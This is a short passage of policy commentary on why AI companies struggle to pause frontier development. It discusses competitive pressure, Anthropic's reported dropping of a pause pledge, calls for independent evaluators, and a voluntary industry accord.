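A company that pauses alone falls further behind the longer it waits. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, the length of tasks that agents can handle grows by about 8% in two weeks and by a factor of 2.6 in six months. A company can probably recover from a two-week pause, but it could lose many of its customers during a six-month one. Anthropic had already acknowledged this pressure in February, when it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

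In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Evaluators might catch a dangerous agent sooner, but a rival that kept going while others slowed down would still gain an advantage.

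Governments could remove it with a limit that applied to everyone. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want stricter antitrust enforcement so that startups can build something other than automation. That could make a pause harder to agree on, because every additional company able to train a frontier model would also have to agree.
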